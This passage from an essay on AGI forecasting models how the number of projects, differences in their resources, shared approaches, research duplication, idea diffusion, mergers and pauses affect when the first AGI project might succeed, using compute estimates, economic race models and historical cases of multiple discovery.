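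Rare jumps also widen the range of possible arrival dates. A 243-fold gain every five years is the same average rate as a threefold gain every year. Suppose the jumps come at random, once every five years on average, with no smaller gains in between. If computing power grows fourfold a year, the median wait for AGI is 3.5 years, compared with 2.8 under steady threefold gains. There is an 18% chance that AGI arrives within about a year, and a 37% chance that no jump comes within five years, by which time growth in computing power alone closes the gap.

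With computing power growing 1.5-fold, the median is again about 3.5 years, earlier than the 4.6 years for steady progress. But there is a one in ten chance of waiting more than 11.5 years, which the steady-progress estimate does not show.

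## How the number of projects changes the date of the first success

The measured speed of algorithmic progress describes the whole field. But AGI arrives when the first project succeeds, so the date also depends on how many projects are trying and how much they differ.

### Counting the projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, has tried twice to list every AGI project in the world. Its 2017 survey found 45 active projects in 30 countries. Its *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 in 37 countries.

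Nearly all of that increase came from a wider search. The 2020 team added reader suggestions and searches of Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. With these sources, they found that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017. Thirteen of those had stopped by 2020, and fifteen new ones had started.

A project counted as active if it had published anything in the previous three years, even if it had since closed. Groups that worked only on deep learning, the method behind today's language models, counted only if they said they were trying to build AGI. Without this rule, they would have outnumbered the other projects.

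The total of 72 is a lower bound, because the team used only published information and searched mainly in English. Six of the 70 projects from 2017 launched their websites only later, so the first survey could not have found them. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that about six more projects were still undetected in 2020.

The projects also varied greatly in size. Many had five or fewer full-time staff, and the largest were over 100 times the size of the smallest. The four largest were OpenAI, DeepMind and two academic projects in Lausanne that were trying to simulate brains.

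### The field in 2026

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) lists seven American companies and fifteen Chinese ones that build their own models. Only five of those 22 were in the 2020 survey in any form: OpenAI, Google, Meta, Baidu and Tencent. Anthropic, for example, was founded in 2021.

Gul sees the American frontier as a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while in China dozens of companies can build competitive models. One of them, the food-delivery company Meituan, released its LongCat 2.0 model in June 2026 after training it entirely on Chinese chips. But Gul also thinks Chinese companies care more about practical uses than about AGI, so some of the fifteen may not be AGI projects.

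AI development looks more concentrated when we count models instead of companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a hand-picked list of 95 notable models from 2025. OpenAI released 19 of them, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. American organisations produced 50 and Chinese ones 30.

Computing power is harder to count because developers rarely say which chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates it from electricity use, spending and data centres. It expresses the estimates as the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

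| Developer | Computing power in December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55 to 0.7 million |

These five probably have far more computing power than all other AGI projects combined, though Epoch AI has not yet estimated how much Chinese developers have. One of the few clues to what they have is Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the five's combined share of the world's AI computing power at under half. The rest runs things like recommendation systems, smaller language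 models and services for cloud customers.

A third group is the "neolabs", young companies that famous researchers have founded to try other routes to the frontier. Radical Ventures, which has invested in several of them, counts more than 40 that have raised $40 billion in total. Many founders think that simply making language models bigger has stopped working. Sara Hooker of Adaption Labs, which wants models that adapt cheaply to each new task, told Fortune (2026) that the industry had reached a "reckoning point".

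*The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, written by the forecasting company FutureSearch in August 2026 and updated since, forecasts when each of six of the richest neolabs will first have a "frontier model". For a company that releases its models, this means a model in the top five of a recognised ranking, which is a much easier milestone than AGI.

| Neolab | Approach | Forecast power supply, end of 2028 | 10% chance of a frontier model by | Median |
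|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Undisclosed | 0.29 GW | November 2027 | April 2031 |
| Reflection AI | Models that anyone can download | 0.12 GW | June 2028 | October 2031 |
| Thinking Machines | Large models, sold early to businesses | 0.9 GW | July 2028 | January 2032 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Learning from experience instead of human data | 0.16 GW | August 2029 | October 2036 |
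| Discovery Loop | Automating research, mostly with other companies' models | 0.21 GW | June 2029 | January 2038 |
| AMI Labs | World models | 0.028 GW | September 2030 | June 2039 |

The medians for Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs are late partly because the milestone depends on a ranking of language models, which might not show a breakthrough in world models for years.

Undisclosed work could make any of these counts too low. A project as large as OpenAI would be hard to hide, because it would have needed 10 to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI knows little about how much computing power Microsoft and Amazon devote to their own frontier models. Small projects are much easier to miss. Safe Superintelligence has only about 50 staff and releases nothing, and outsiders know about it mainly because its co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, is famous.

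Outsiders can probably list nearly all the large projects, but they can't tell how close each one is to general AI, and judging this is becoming harder. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size, amount of training data or training time of their most resource-intensive models.

### Unequal projects

Counting projects gives a five-person start-up the same weight as Google DeepMind. Whether this is a serious mistake depends on what is still needed to build AGI.

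Suppose there are 50 small projects and one large one with 100 times the resources of each small one. If a project's hazard rate is proportional to its resources, the large project provides 100/150 of the total hazard, or two-thirds. If the hazard rate grows with the square root of resources, it provides 10/60, or 17%. If resources make no difference, it provides 1/51, or 2%, and this is the only one of the three cases where 51 is the right number of projects to use.

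If the remaining work is mostly scaling up, the answer is probably closer to two-thirds. The six neolabs are forecast to have a total of about 1.7 gigawatts at the end of 2028, less than the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI alone had three years earlier. The small projects matter much more if the missing piece is an idea that thirty people could develop in a year, as Byrnes believes.

Total computing power also overstates how much research the largest companies do. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training and the rest to serve users.

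### The wait for the first success

Let *n* projects each have a constant hazard rate *h*. The chance that one of them has still not succeeded after *t* years is *e*<sup>−*ht*</sup>. If the projects are independent, the chance that none has succeeded is that number multiplied by itself *n* times:

(*e*<sup>−*ht*</sup>)<sup>*n*</sup> = *e*<sup>−*nht*</sup>

This is the same curve as for a single project with hazard *nh*. The average wait for the first success is therefore 1/(*nh*).

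With *h* at 5% a year, the results are:

| Projects | Average wait | Median wait | Chance of a success within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 13.9 years | 39% |
| 2 | 10 years | 6.9 years | 63% |
| 5 | 4 years | 2.8 years | 92% |
| 10 | 2 years | 1.4 years | 99% |

(A 5% chance once a year gives 40% over ten years. The 39% here comes from applying the hazard continuously.)

The second project shortens the average wait by ten years, while the eleventh shortens it by about two months. So the difference between one project and five matters a great deal, and the difference between 45 and 72 matters much less.

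If the projects have different hazards, we add the hazards together. One project at 5% and nine at 0.5% each have a total hazard of 9.5%, so the average wait is 10.5 years. The chance that the strongest project comes first is its share of the total, 5/9.5 or 53%.

An estimate based on seventy years without AGI, such as Davidson's, already covers everyone who was trying to build it, so multiplying it by the number of projects would count them twice. A forecaster can instead adjust the estimate for expected changes in that number. For example, if the number of equally capable, independent projects doubled at the start of 2026, Davidson's calendar-year estimate for 2026 to 2036 would rise from 2.9% to about 5.7%.

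FutureSearch's table shows how much the date of the first success can differ from any one project's forecast. By July 2028, Safe Superintelligence, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines each have at least a 10% chance of having a frontier model. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them has succeeded by then is at least 27%. By January 2032, each has at least a 50% chance, and the chance of at least one success is at least 87.5%. The earliest median for a single project is April 2031, which is too late as a median for the first success.

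The three outcomes are probably not independent, though. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep pulling ahead, it becomes harder for each of the three to reach the top five. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, the chance that at least one of the three gets there by July 2028 would be not much more than 10%.

#### Why the spread matters

If the hazard is constant, a project might succeed tomorrow or in fifty years. But real projects often need a minimum amount of time, and when they do, adding projects brings the first success forward by less.

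The economist Richard Nelson studied a version of this problem in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961). In it, a single sponsor, such as an air force, needs a new component and has several possible designs, but early estimates of their cost and performance are unreliable. The sponsor can therefore pay for several designs at once, learn more about each, and continue with the best. Nelson showed that this is most worthwhile when cost and performance are very uncertain, the early stages are cheap, and a little work improves the estimates a lot.

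Suppose ten independent projects will each take ten years on average, and their completion times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years. The fastest project will then take 6.9 years on average. If the standard deviation is four years, the fastest will take 3.8 years on average. If each project instead has a constant hazard, meaning that an unfinished project is as likely to succeed in one year as in any other, the standard deviation is also ten years and the fastest will take one year on average.

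If AGI needs several breakthroughs, the effect of extra projects depends on whether they share their results. For example, if it needs five breakthroughs in sequence and a single project takes an average of two years to make each one, that project would take ten years on average. With ten projects working separately in secret, the average time until the first one finishes would only fall to 4.4 years, because one of them would have to be lucky several times in a row. If they all shared each breakthrough immediately, the average would be one year. The formula 1/(*nh*) therefore exaggerates the effect of extra projects if they keep secrets and the remaining work has many steps.

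### How rivals change each other's effort

In Nelson's model, one sponsor controls every design and can decide how much to spend on each. But AI companies compete, so a new project may also change what the existing ones do.

Economists began to model this in the 1970s as a patent race, in which the first firm to make an invention wins the whole prize. Glenn Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that identical firms each choose how much to invest once, at the start. A larger investment gives a firm a higher hazard rate, which is its chance of succeeding per unit of time if it hasn't yet succeeded. Loury proved that each firm invests less when it has more rivals, because its chance of winning is smaller. The first success still tends to come sooner, because the extra firms more than make up for the lower investment by each firm.

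Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980) changed one assumption in Loury's model, so that firms pay for research as they go and stop when one of them wins. With more rivals, the race is likely to end sooner, so each firm expects to pay its running costs for less time. Lee and Wilde proved that each firm then spends at a higher rate, which brings the first success forward by more than the extra firms alone would.

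The size of the difference depends on the parameters. The table below assumes that a project's hazard grows with the square root of its spending and the interest rate is 5%. In each model, the value of the prize is set so that a project without rivals chooses a hazard of 5%.

| Projects | Average wait if effort stays fixed | If projects invest at the start (Loury) | If projects pay as they go (Lee and Wilde) |
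|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| 2 | 10 years | 10.7 years | 8.5 years |
| 5 | 4 years | 5.5 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 | 2 years | 3.6 years | 1.4 years |

With ten projects, the hazard of each falls to 2.8% in Loury's model and rises to 7.1% in Lee and Wilde's. The simple formula gives a result between the two, and in this example it is off by less than a factor of two.

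AI companies have both kinds of cost. Reflection AI pays SpaceX $150 million a month for chips under a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice, which is close to Lee and Wilde's assumption. Thinking Machines' deal with Nvidia for at least a gigawatt of computers, starting in early 2027, looks more like Loury's.

Spending has risen as the competition has grown. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Lee and Wilde's model predicts such a rise, but this is weak evidence for the model because both companies also had fast-growing revenue and customers to serve, and would probably have bought many more chips without any race.

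The prize is the least realistic part of both models. OpenAI and Anthropic both earn tens of billions of dollars a year, so second place in AI has been very valuable so far. If companies expect that to continue with AGI, the fear of losing should affect their spending less than it does in the models. In both models, every firm can also buy more research at an unchanged price, which is not possible when they are all bidding for the same chips.

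### When projects share an approach

The analysis so far assumes that projects succeed or fail independently. This is the assumption most likely to be wrong, because many projects are trying the same approach.

Suppose ten projects share an approach that has a 50% chance of being workable, and none can succeed if it isn't. If it is workable, each project has a 5% chance of succeeding each year, and the chance that at least one succeeds within ten years is about 99%. The overall chance of a success within ten years is therefore 50% × 99%, or just under 50%. Adding a thousand more projects using the same approach could not raise it above 50%.

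Five of the projects could switch to a second approach, with the total number of projects and the effort of each unchanged. The second approach also has a 50% chance of being workable, independently of the first. Each group of five then has a 50% × 92%, or 46%, chance of success within ten years, and the chance that at least one group succeeds is 1 − 0.54², or about 71%.

| Ten projects divided among | Chance within one year | Chance within ten years | Chance of ever succeeding |
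|---|---|---|---|
| One approach | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Two approaches | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| Five approaches | 22% | 85% | 97% |
| Ten approaches | 22% | 89% | 99.9% |

The number of distinct approaches can matter more than the number of projects, though it makes almost no difference in the first year. Variety mainly removes the long delays that occur when every project has spent a decade on an approach that could never work.

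Failure is also more informative when projects share an approach. If ten projects went five years without success, the chance that their shared approach could work would fall from 50% to about 8%. A forecaster who treated the projects as independent would keep predicting success within two years.

A second approach can be worth trying even if it is less promising than the first. Moving half of the ten projects to the second approach raises the chance of success within ten years if that approach has more than about an 8% chance of being workable. With a five-year deadline, it needs more than a 22% chance, because losing five projects then lowers the main approach's chance of success by more.

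The gain from dividing projects between approaches also depends on how doubtful the main approach is. If the main approach has a 90% chance of being workable and the alternative has a 50% chance, dividing the projects equally raises the chance of success within ten years only from 89% to 91%. The number of approaches should therefore matter little to people who think language models will lead to AGI, but it should be one of the main inputs to a forecast for the 76% of respondents in the 2025 survey who doubted that scaling up current methods would be enough.

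#### How many approaches are there?

The number of approaches being tried depends on how finely we divide them. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online guide last updated in February 2026, lists representative AGI projects with different theories of intelligence. Some imitate the structure of the brain, some build in separate functions such as memory and planning, and some start from a mathematical principle. All the large language models share one entry, ChatGPT, because Wang considers them similar enough at that level of description. By that standard, most of the Chinese developers and the five companies with the most computing power are pursuing one approach.

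Radical Ventures divides the neolabs more finely, into six groups. They are working on:

- world models
- AI that improves its own design
- learning by trial and error in simulators
- models that keep learning after training
- diffusion, which produces whole blocks of text at once and then refines them
- energy-based models, which score complete answers against a set of constraints

The six groups' chances of success are not independent, because most of the groups use deep learning and an obstacle that affects all neural networks would stop nearly all of them. Diffusion is largely a way to produce text faster, so it would probably fail wherever ordinary language models fail. Some of the ideas could also be combined. For example, a world model that keeps learning after training would belong to two of the groups.

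Many of the founders also have similar backgrounds. Radical Ventures counted more than 40 who came from DeepMind. Projects in the 2020 survey often shared staff or a parent organisation too, though Fitzgerald and colleagues found fewer such links among the newly discovered projects.

Projects with different ideas can also fail together for reasons unrelated to those ideas. According to Stanford HAI, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A war or an earthquake in Taiwan could therefore lower the hazard rate of nearly every large project at once. Meituan's model shows that a developer can train a competitive model without Nvidia's chips.

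A single company can also pursue several approaches. Google DeepMind has worked on games, robots and world models as well as language models. Counting each large company as one attempt at one approach therefore understates how varied the field is.

Two to four largely independent approaches seems a more reasonable number for a forecast than one or forty. This is only a judgement, and nearly all the computing power is used on one of them.

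### Why projects crowd together

Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin (1987) argued in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that competition leads companies to choose projects that are too similar. A company that tries something different raises the chance that somebody succeeds, but it does not get the whole benefit.

Suppose two companies compete for a $100 million prize, which they share if both succeed. The familiar approach has a 50% chance of working, and if it works for one company, it works for both. If both use it, each wins $25 million on average.

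Suppose one company considers switching to an independent approach with a 30% chance of working. Switching would raise the chance that at least one company succeeds from 50% to 65%. But it would lower that company's expected prize from $25 million to $22.5 million, while raising its rival's from $25 million to $42.5 million, so the company doesn't switch. It would switch only if the new approach had more than a one in three chance of working, even though any chance would make a success more likely.

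This fits Alexander's observation that the leading companies have little reason to take a risk on anything else while language models keep improving. It explains the neolabs less well, since investors have given them billions of dollars to do something different. They may take that risk partly because they are small. If everyone uses the same approach and the hazard is proportional to computing power, a company with 1% of the computing power has roughly a 1% chance of winning. A 2% chance of succeeding first with a different approach would be better. Dasgupta and Maskin also found that competition for a single prize can make firms take too much risk, because coming close to winning is worth no more than failing completely.

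FutureSearch argues that investors in neolabs must expect language models to stop improving, because otherwise OpenAI or Anthropic will build superintelligence before any neolab has a competitive model. If that is right, neolabs hardly change the median forecast, but they could still matter a lot if today's approach fails.

Those cases have little funding. By Radical Ventures' figures, the neolabs pursuing general intelligence have raised $15 billion, compared with nearly $400 billion for the established frontier companies. How the money divides between approaches is unknown, because some of the $15 billion is going into ordinary language models and some of the $400 billion into alternatives to them.

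## Duplicated work, copying and shared computing power

The formula 1/(*nh*) for the average wait assumes that each of the *n* projects does work nobody else would have done. But projects repeat each other's experiments, copy each other's successes and compete for the same chips, so doubling the number of projects may not halve the wait.

### The research function

Economists often describe the effect of extra research with a function that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

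growth rate of *A* = θ*A*<sup>−β</sup>*I*<sup>λ</sup>

Here *A* is the level of technology, such as the efficiency of AI algorithms, *I* is the amount of research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β sets how much harder each further percentage gain becomes as the technology improves. The parallelisation exponent λ sets how much extra simultaneous effort speeds up the work. Davidson's priors are based on the special case where λ = 1 and β = 1 − φ.

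The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculate that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. Economists usually expect a smaller gain because the newcomers duplicate some of the existing work, and they call this loss "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.4, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 1.3, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 2.5.

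If the amount of effort stays constant, the wait for a given level of technology is proportional to 1/*I*<sup>λ</sup>, whatever β is. Doubling the number of researchers cuts a ten-year wait to 7.6 years instead of five. It helps even less in a field that is already growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues quote estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. If staff numbers already double every year and AGI is five years away, an extra doubling today brings it forward by only about nine months.

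### Ten thousand people for one year

We can use this function to test Sandberg's claim that 10,000 people working for one year probably could not match 1,000 people working for ten years. The last column shows how long the larger group would need to match the smaller one.

| λ | Pace with twice the researchers | Pace with ten times the researchers | Time for 10,000 people to match 1,000 people working for ten years |
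|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.15× | 1.6× | 6.3 years |
| 0.4 | 1.3× | 2.5× | 4.0 years |
| 0.75 | 1.7× | 5.6× | 1.8 years |
| 1 | 2× | 10× | 1 year |

The claim is true for any λ below 1. When λ is 0.4, the larger group does only about a quarter of the necessary work in its first year and wastes three-quarters of its labour, but it still finishes six years before the smaller group. Anyone who cares more about the finish date than about wasted labour would choose the larger group.

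The function may overstate how much very large groups speed up the work, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. With λ at 0.4, the function implies that a thousand times as many people would cut ten years of work to under eight months. But if the work included five three-month training runs, each dependent on the one before, it would take at least fifteen months.

### How well do we know λ?

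Estimates of λ vary widely. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined published estimates and found an average of about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier studies of patents and national research with values from 0.10 to 0.85, mostly below 0.5. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75. Bloom and colleagues had tried that value in a 2017 version of their paper to check their results, and wrote that there was no consensus on the right one.

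For AI research, Davidson now uses a median of about 0.4 but says there is "really not much evidence pinning this down". It could be as low as 0.2.

The main difficulty is that research effort and technology usually grow together. If the number of researchers rises steadily and technology improves at a constant rate, the extra researchers may be very productive while ideas get much harder to find, or they may mostly duplicate each other's work while ideas get only a little harder to find. For American productivity, λ = 1 with β = 3.1 fits the long-run trend about as well as λ = 0.4 with β = 1.2.

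Erdil and colleagues show that the American data can settle little. They had 66 yearly observations, but effort and technology were so closely correlated that these gave only about as much information as three observations for separating the two exponents. Their estimate of λ was 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, so they could not rule out zero, which would mean that the number of researchers made no difference.

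They got a much more precise estimate, 0.39 with a standard error of 0.08, from the chess program Stockfish. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers, and the number of tests varied enough from month to month to separate the two effects. The estimate is close to Davidson's 0.4, but it measures effort in tests per day rather than people, so it is better evidence about the value of extra experiments than of extra researchers. The number of tests may also have risen when the developers had promising ideas to try.

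For computer vision, a field closer to modern AI, Erdil and colleagues had a single average rate of progress for the decade from 2012. Their central estimate of λ was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.3 to 6. A forecaster who uses a λ of 0.4 should therefore also check the result with 0.2 and 0.75.

Bloom and colleagues add that λ may be lower in the short run than in the long run. If a government doubled the research budget in a single year, it would have to hire less able people, and many of them would duplicate each other's work. The same expansion over ten years should cause fewer of these problems. So a sudden rush of new AI projects probably speeds up progress less than gradual growth to the same number.

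### One pooled project or ten separate ones

Suppose there are enough people and chips for ten equal projects, each of which would take ten years on average to build AGI alone. A funder could keep them separate, without sharing results, or combine them into one project ten times the size. The table shows how the average wait for the first success depends on the number of breakthroughs AGI needs in sequence. If it needs only one, success is mostly a matter of luck, but over many breakthroughs the luck averages out and steady progress matters more.

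| Breakthroughs needed | Ten separate projects | One pooled project, λ = 0.4 | One pooled project, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 years | 4.0 years | 1.8 years |
| 2 | 2.3 years | 4.0 years | 1.8 years |
| 5 | 4.4 years | 4.0 years | 1.8 years |
| 20 | 6.9 years | 4.0 years | 1.8 years |
| Steady progress, no luck | 10 years | 4.0 years | 1.8 years |

Ten separate projects are much better than one pooled project at finding a single lucky idea, because each is a full extra attempt. If progress is cumulative, splitting the resources slows the leader down, and the other nine projects don't make AGI arrive any sooner. When λ is 0.4, pooling and splitting are about equal if AGI needs four breakthroughs, but when λ is 0.75, pooling is already better if AGI needs two.

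The right λ for a pooled project may differ from economists' estimates. Those estimates usually cover a whole industry or country, where rivals repeat each other's work without knowing it. Colleagues in one organisation can avoid some of that duplication, which would raise λ. But a very large organisation needs more managers and meetings, and it may commit everyone to the same mistaken plan.

Real AI companies fall between these extremes because they learn a good deal from each other. Ten projects that shared each breakthrough immediately and never duplicated work would still need one year on average, however many breakthroughs AGI required. How much projects share can therefore matter more than how many organisations run them.

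### Chips and money

A new project needs chips for its experiments, and in the short run it mostly has to get them from someone else. Cunningham and colleagues quote an estimate that 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

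Much of this experimental work must be the same across companies. If five equal companies ran the same experiments, four-fifths of the work would be repetition. Nobody outside the companies knows the true share of repeated work, because companies rarely publish their failed experiments, which are the ones rivals are most likely to repeat.

Suppose people and chips contribute equally to research effort, so that doubling one while the other stays fixed raises effort by a factor of √2. With λ at 0.4, doubling the number of researchers who share the same chips would raise the pace by only 15%. If people cannot replace chips at all, and every chip is already busy, the extra researchers add nothing. Cunningham and colleagues report that the one attempt to measure how far people can replace chips in AI research was inconclusive.

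Competition may increase total computing power, though. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the largest cloud companies had quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Some of that money would not have been spent if a single company had controlled AI and had no rivals.

If the field is split into five equal projects that share nothing, and progress is cumulative, competition must raise total resources fivefold for each project to be as large as a single pooled one would have been. This threshold is the same for every λ. With some sharing or luck, a smaller increase is enough to make up for the split. We can't tell from the fourfold rise in spending whether the field has passed the threshold, because we can't observe what a monopolist would have spent.

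Extra money also buys less when every project is spending more. If an industry doubles its budget and the price of chips rises by half, it gets only a third more chips. In time, higher prices should lead manufacturers to build more factories, so competition probably speeds up progress towards AGI more over five years than over one.

### How quickly ideas spread

Jones points out that two people can use the same idea at the same time without getting in each other's way, which is impossible with a physical object such as a chip. A breakthrough at one company can therefore speed up every other company that learns about it.

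Projects often find out quickly how to match a rival's advance. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1. The next month, the annual State of AI Report predicted that an open model would beat it on several reasoning tests within a year. The Chinese company DeepSeek released such a model, R1, in January 2025. According to State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*, DeepSeek reported better results than o1 on tests of mathematics and programming.

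DeepSeek published the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone could download and study it. OpenAI's results had already shown everyone that the approach worked, which is valuable to know even without the details of the method. Rumours can have a similar effect, as they did before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes attempt.

People also take ideas with them when they change jobs, as the many neolab founders from DeepMind did. A method can therefore spread even if the company that developed it keeps it out of its papers.

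Several groups measure how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts back to the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score as an open one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects a series of such measurements. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete, using data from the evaluation group METR.

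| Comparison | Date | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (Raschka) | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Best open-weight models, general ability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Best open-weight models, general ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight models, length of tasks (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Best open-weight model, cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
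| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese open-weight model (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models as a whole have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

These lags are probably too short. Developers can prepare their models for well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, which combines 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on those whose questions are secret. The choice of test matters for individual models too. On 35 benchmarks that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published for its Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but Claude Fable 5 on only 12, as scaling01 (2026) reports in *Have Chinese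 AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. The date when general AI software arrives depends on those unreleased models. If a company waits three months to release a model, a rival that appears four months behind is actually seven months behind.

Catching up is also easier than leading, because the follower knows which approach works and can train on the leader's output. So a four-month lag doesn't mean the follower would have had the idea on its own four months later.

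#### Do secret methods keep companies ahead?

Mertens and colleagues' study of 809 models is the largest test of this question. They estimate that persistent differences between companies explain 14 to 18% of the variation in performance. But these differences don't match the ranking of the leading companies. Microsoft appears to use its computing power about 60 times as efficiently as small developers do, while DeepSeek appears to be only 2.3 times as efficient as they are.

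Microsoft's figure suggests that much of the "secret sauce" is skill at making small models good. The study counts using a larger model as a teacher among a company's own techniques, so part of the advantage may be copying. Computing power also plays a large role in the strongest models. These findings give little support to the idea that one company has a secret method its rivals could not replace.

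However, the data end in March 2025, and companies have since become more secretive about their most expensive models. Epoch AI found a slightly longer lag in the first months of 2026 than in October 2025. This small increase could have causes other than secrecy, such as a chip shortage among the followers.

### Would somebody else have found it?

If one project stopped, general AI would be delayed by however long the next project took to make the same discoveries. Scientists often make the same discovery independently, and past cases give some idea of how long that delay might be. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They argued that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the knowledge it builds on exists.

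The sociologist Robert Merton studied 264 such cases in the early 1960s. The discoveries came within a year of each other in about a fifth of them, and at least ten years apart in about a third. So even when somebody else did make the discovery, it could have come much later without the first discoverer.

The psychologist Dean Simonton (1979) examined 579 discoveries made by more than one person and found that 449 had two discoverers and 104 had three. If discoverers turn up at random, the number per discovery follows a Poisson distribution, and these two counts imply an average of about 0.7 discoverers per discovery. Roughly 70% of all the discoveries that anyone made would then have had just one discoverer. This fits a process that depends heavily on chance better than one in which each discovery is bound to happen at a particular time.

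Even when a discovery has only one recorded discoverer, others may have been close. Merton pointed out that scientists often abandon a line of work when they hear that someone has already finished it, so many near-duplicates go unrecorded. This also makes the gaps between first and second discoveries look shorter, because where news travels fast, we never see the second discoveries that would have taken another ten years.

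The leading AI companies are more alike than most of the scientists on these lists. They hire from the same groups, read the same papers and use similar chips and models. For improvements to language models, the gap between the first company and the second is probably months, as when GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month after Grok 4's release. For an idea outside the shared approach, such as a new kind of world model, only one or two groups may be looking, so the gap could again be ten years or more.

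The effect of a project's exit also depends on what happens to its chips. OpenAI had about 28% of the computing power of the five largest American developers in December 2025. Suppose only these five could build AGI, their hazards were proportional to their computing power, and the average wait was three years. If OpenAI and its chips disappeared, the average wait would rise to about 4.2 years. If the other four took over the chips and used them equally well, it would stay at three years.

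### Merging the leading projects

Some people have proposed that the United States, or a group of Western countries, should have a single AGI project. On the December 2025 estimates, merging the five largest American developers would create a project with 3.6 times the computing power of OpenAI alone. It could train a model using 3.6 times as much computation, which is equal to about ten months of growth at the recent rate. The gain would come only once, because after the merger the project would have to buy new chips to grow.

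If the merged project also had 3.6 times the researchers, its research would be about 1.7 times as fast as OpenAI's with λ at 0.4. A three-year wait would fall to 1.8 years. This estimate is close to the most a merger could save at this λ, because it assumes that the companies now learn nothing from each other and that merging causes no delay.

There are good reasons to expect much less. Davidson thinks a centralised project would probably be more bureaucratic. It would have no domestic rival to push it into spending more, and it might drop the less popular approaches. In the earlier example of ten projects, moving from two independent approaches to one cut the chance of success within ten years from 71% to 50%.

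A merger could also affect projects outside the country. Davidson argues that if the American government pooled all resources to build AGI as soon as possible, China would try much harder both to steal the results and to build its own. AGI might then arrive sooner even if the American project became slower.

Supporters of a single project mostly care about safety rather than speed. Companies in a race have a reason to cut corners, while a single project could slow down without losing to a domestic competitor. Some supporters would even welcome the bureaucracy, because delay gives researchers more time to make AI safe. Davidson replies that regulation could also restrain a race among American companies, and that with several projects, one responsible company could develop safety methods and show that they were commercially practical. If there were only one project, safety would depend on that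 project being responsible.

Davidson worries most about the power a single project would have over everyone else. Davidson suggests a compromise in which a single project does the initial training and safety tests, while more than five companies adapt the model and sell it. This would pool the chips for the largest training runs and keep some competition in later training and in products. Progress in those later stages might continue at close to its present speed.

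A merger would make the arrival date of AGI depend much more on the decisions of one organisation. I would not assume that this brings the date forward or pushes it back, so a forecaster who expects a merger should widen the range of dates in both directions.

### If only the leader pauses

Suppose the leading project would reach AGI in 24 months and its closest rival in 27. A two-month pause by the leader would delay AGI by two months. If the leader paused for a year, or permanently, the rival would get there first and the delay would be only three months. A pause by the leader alone can therefore delay AGI by no more than its lead, as long as the rival continues at the same speed.

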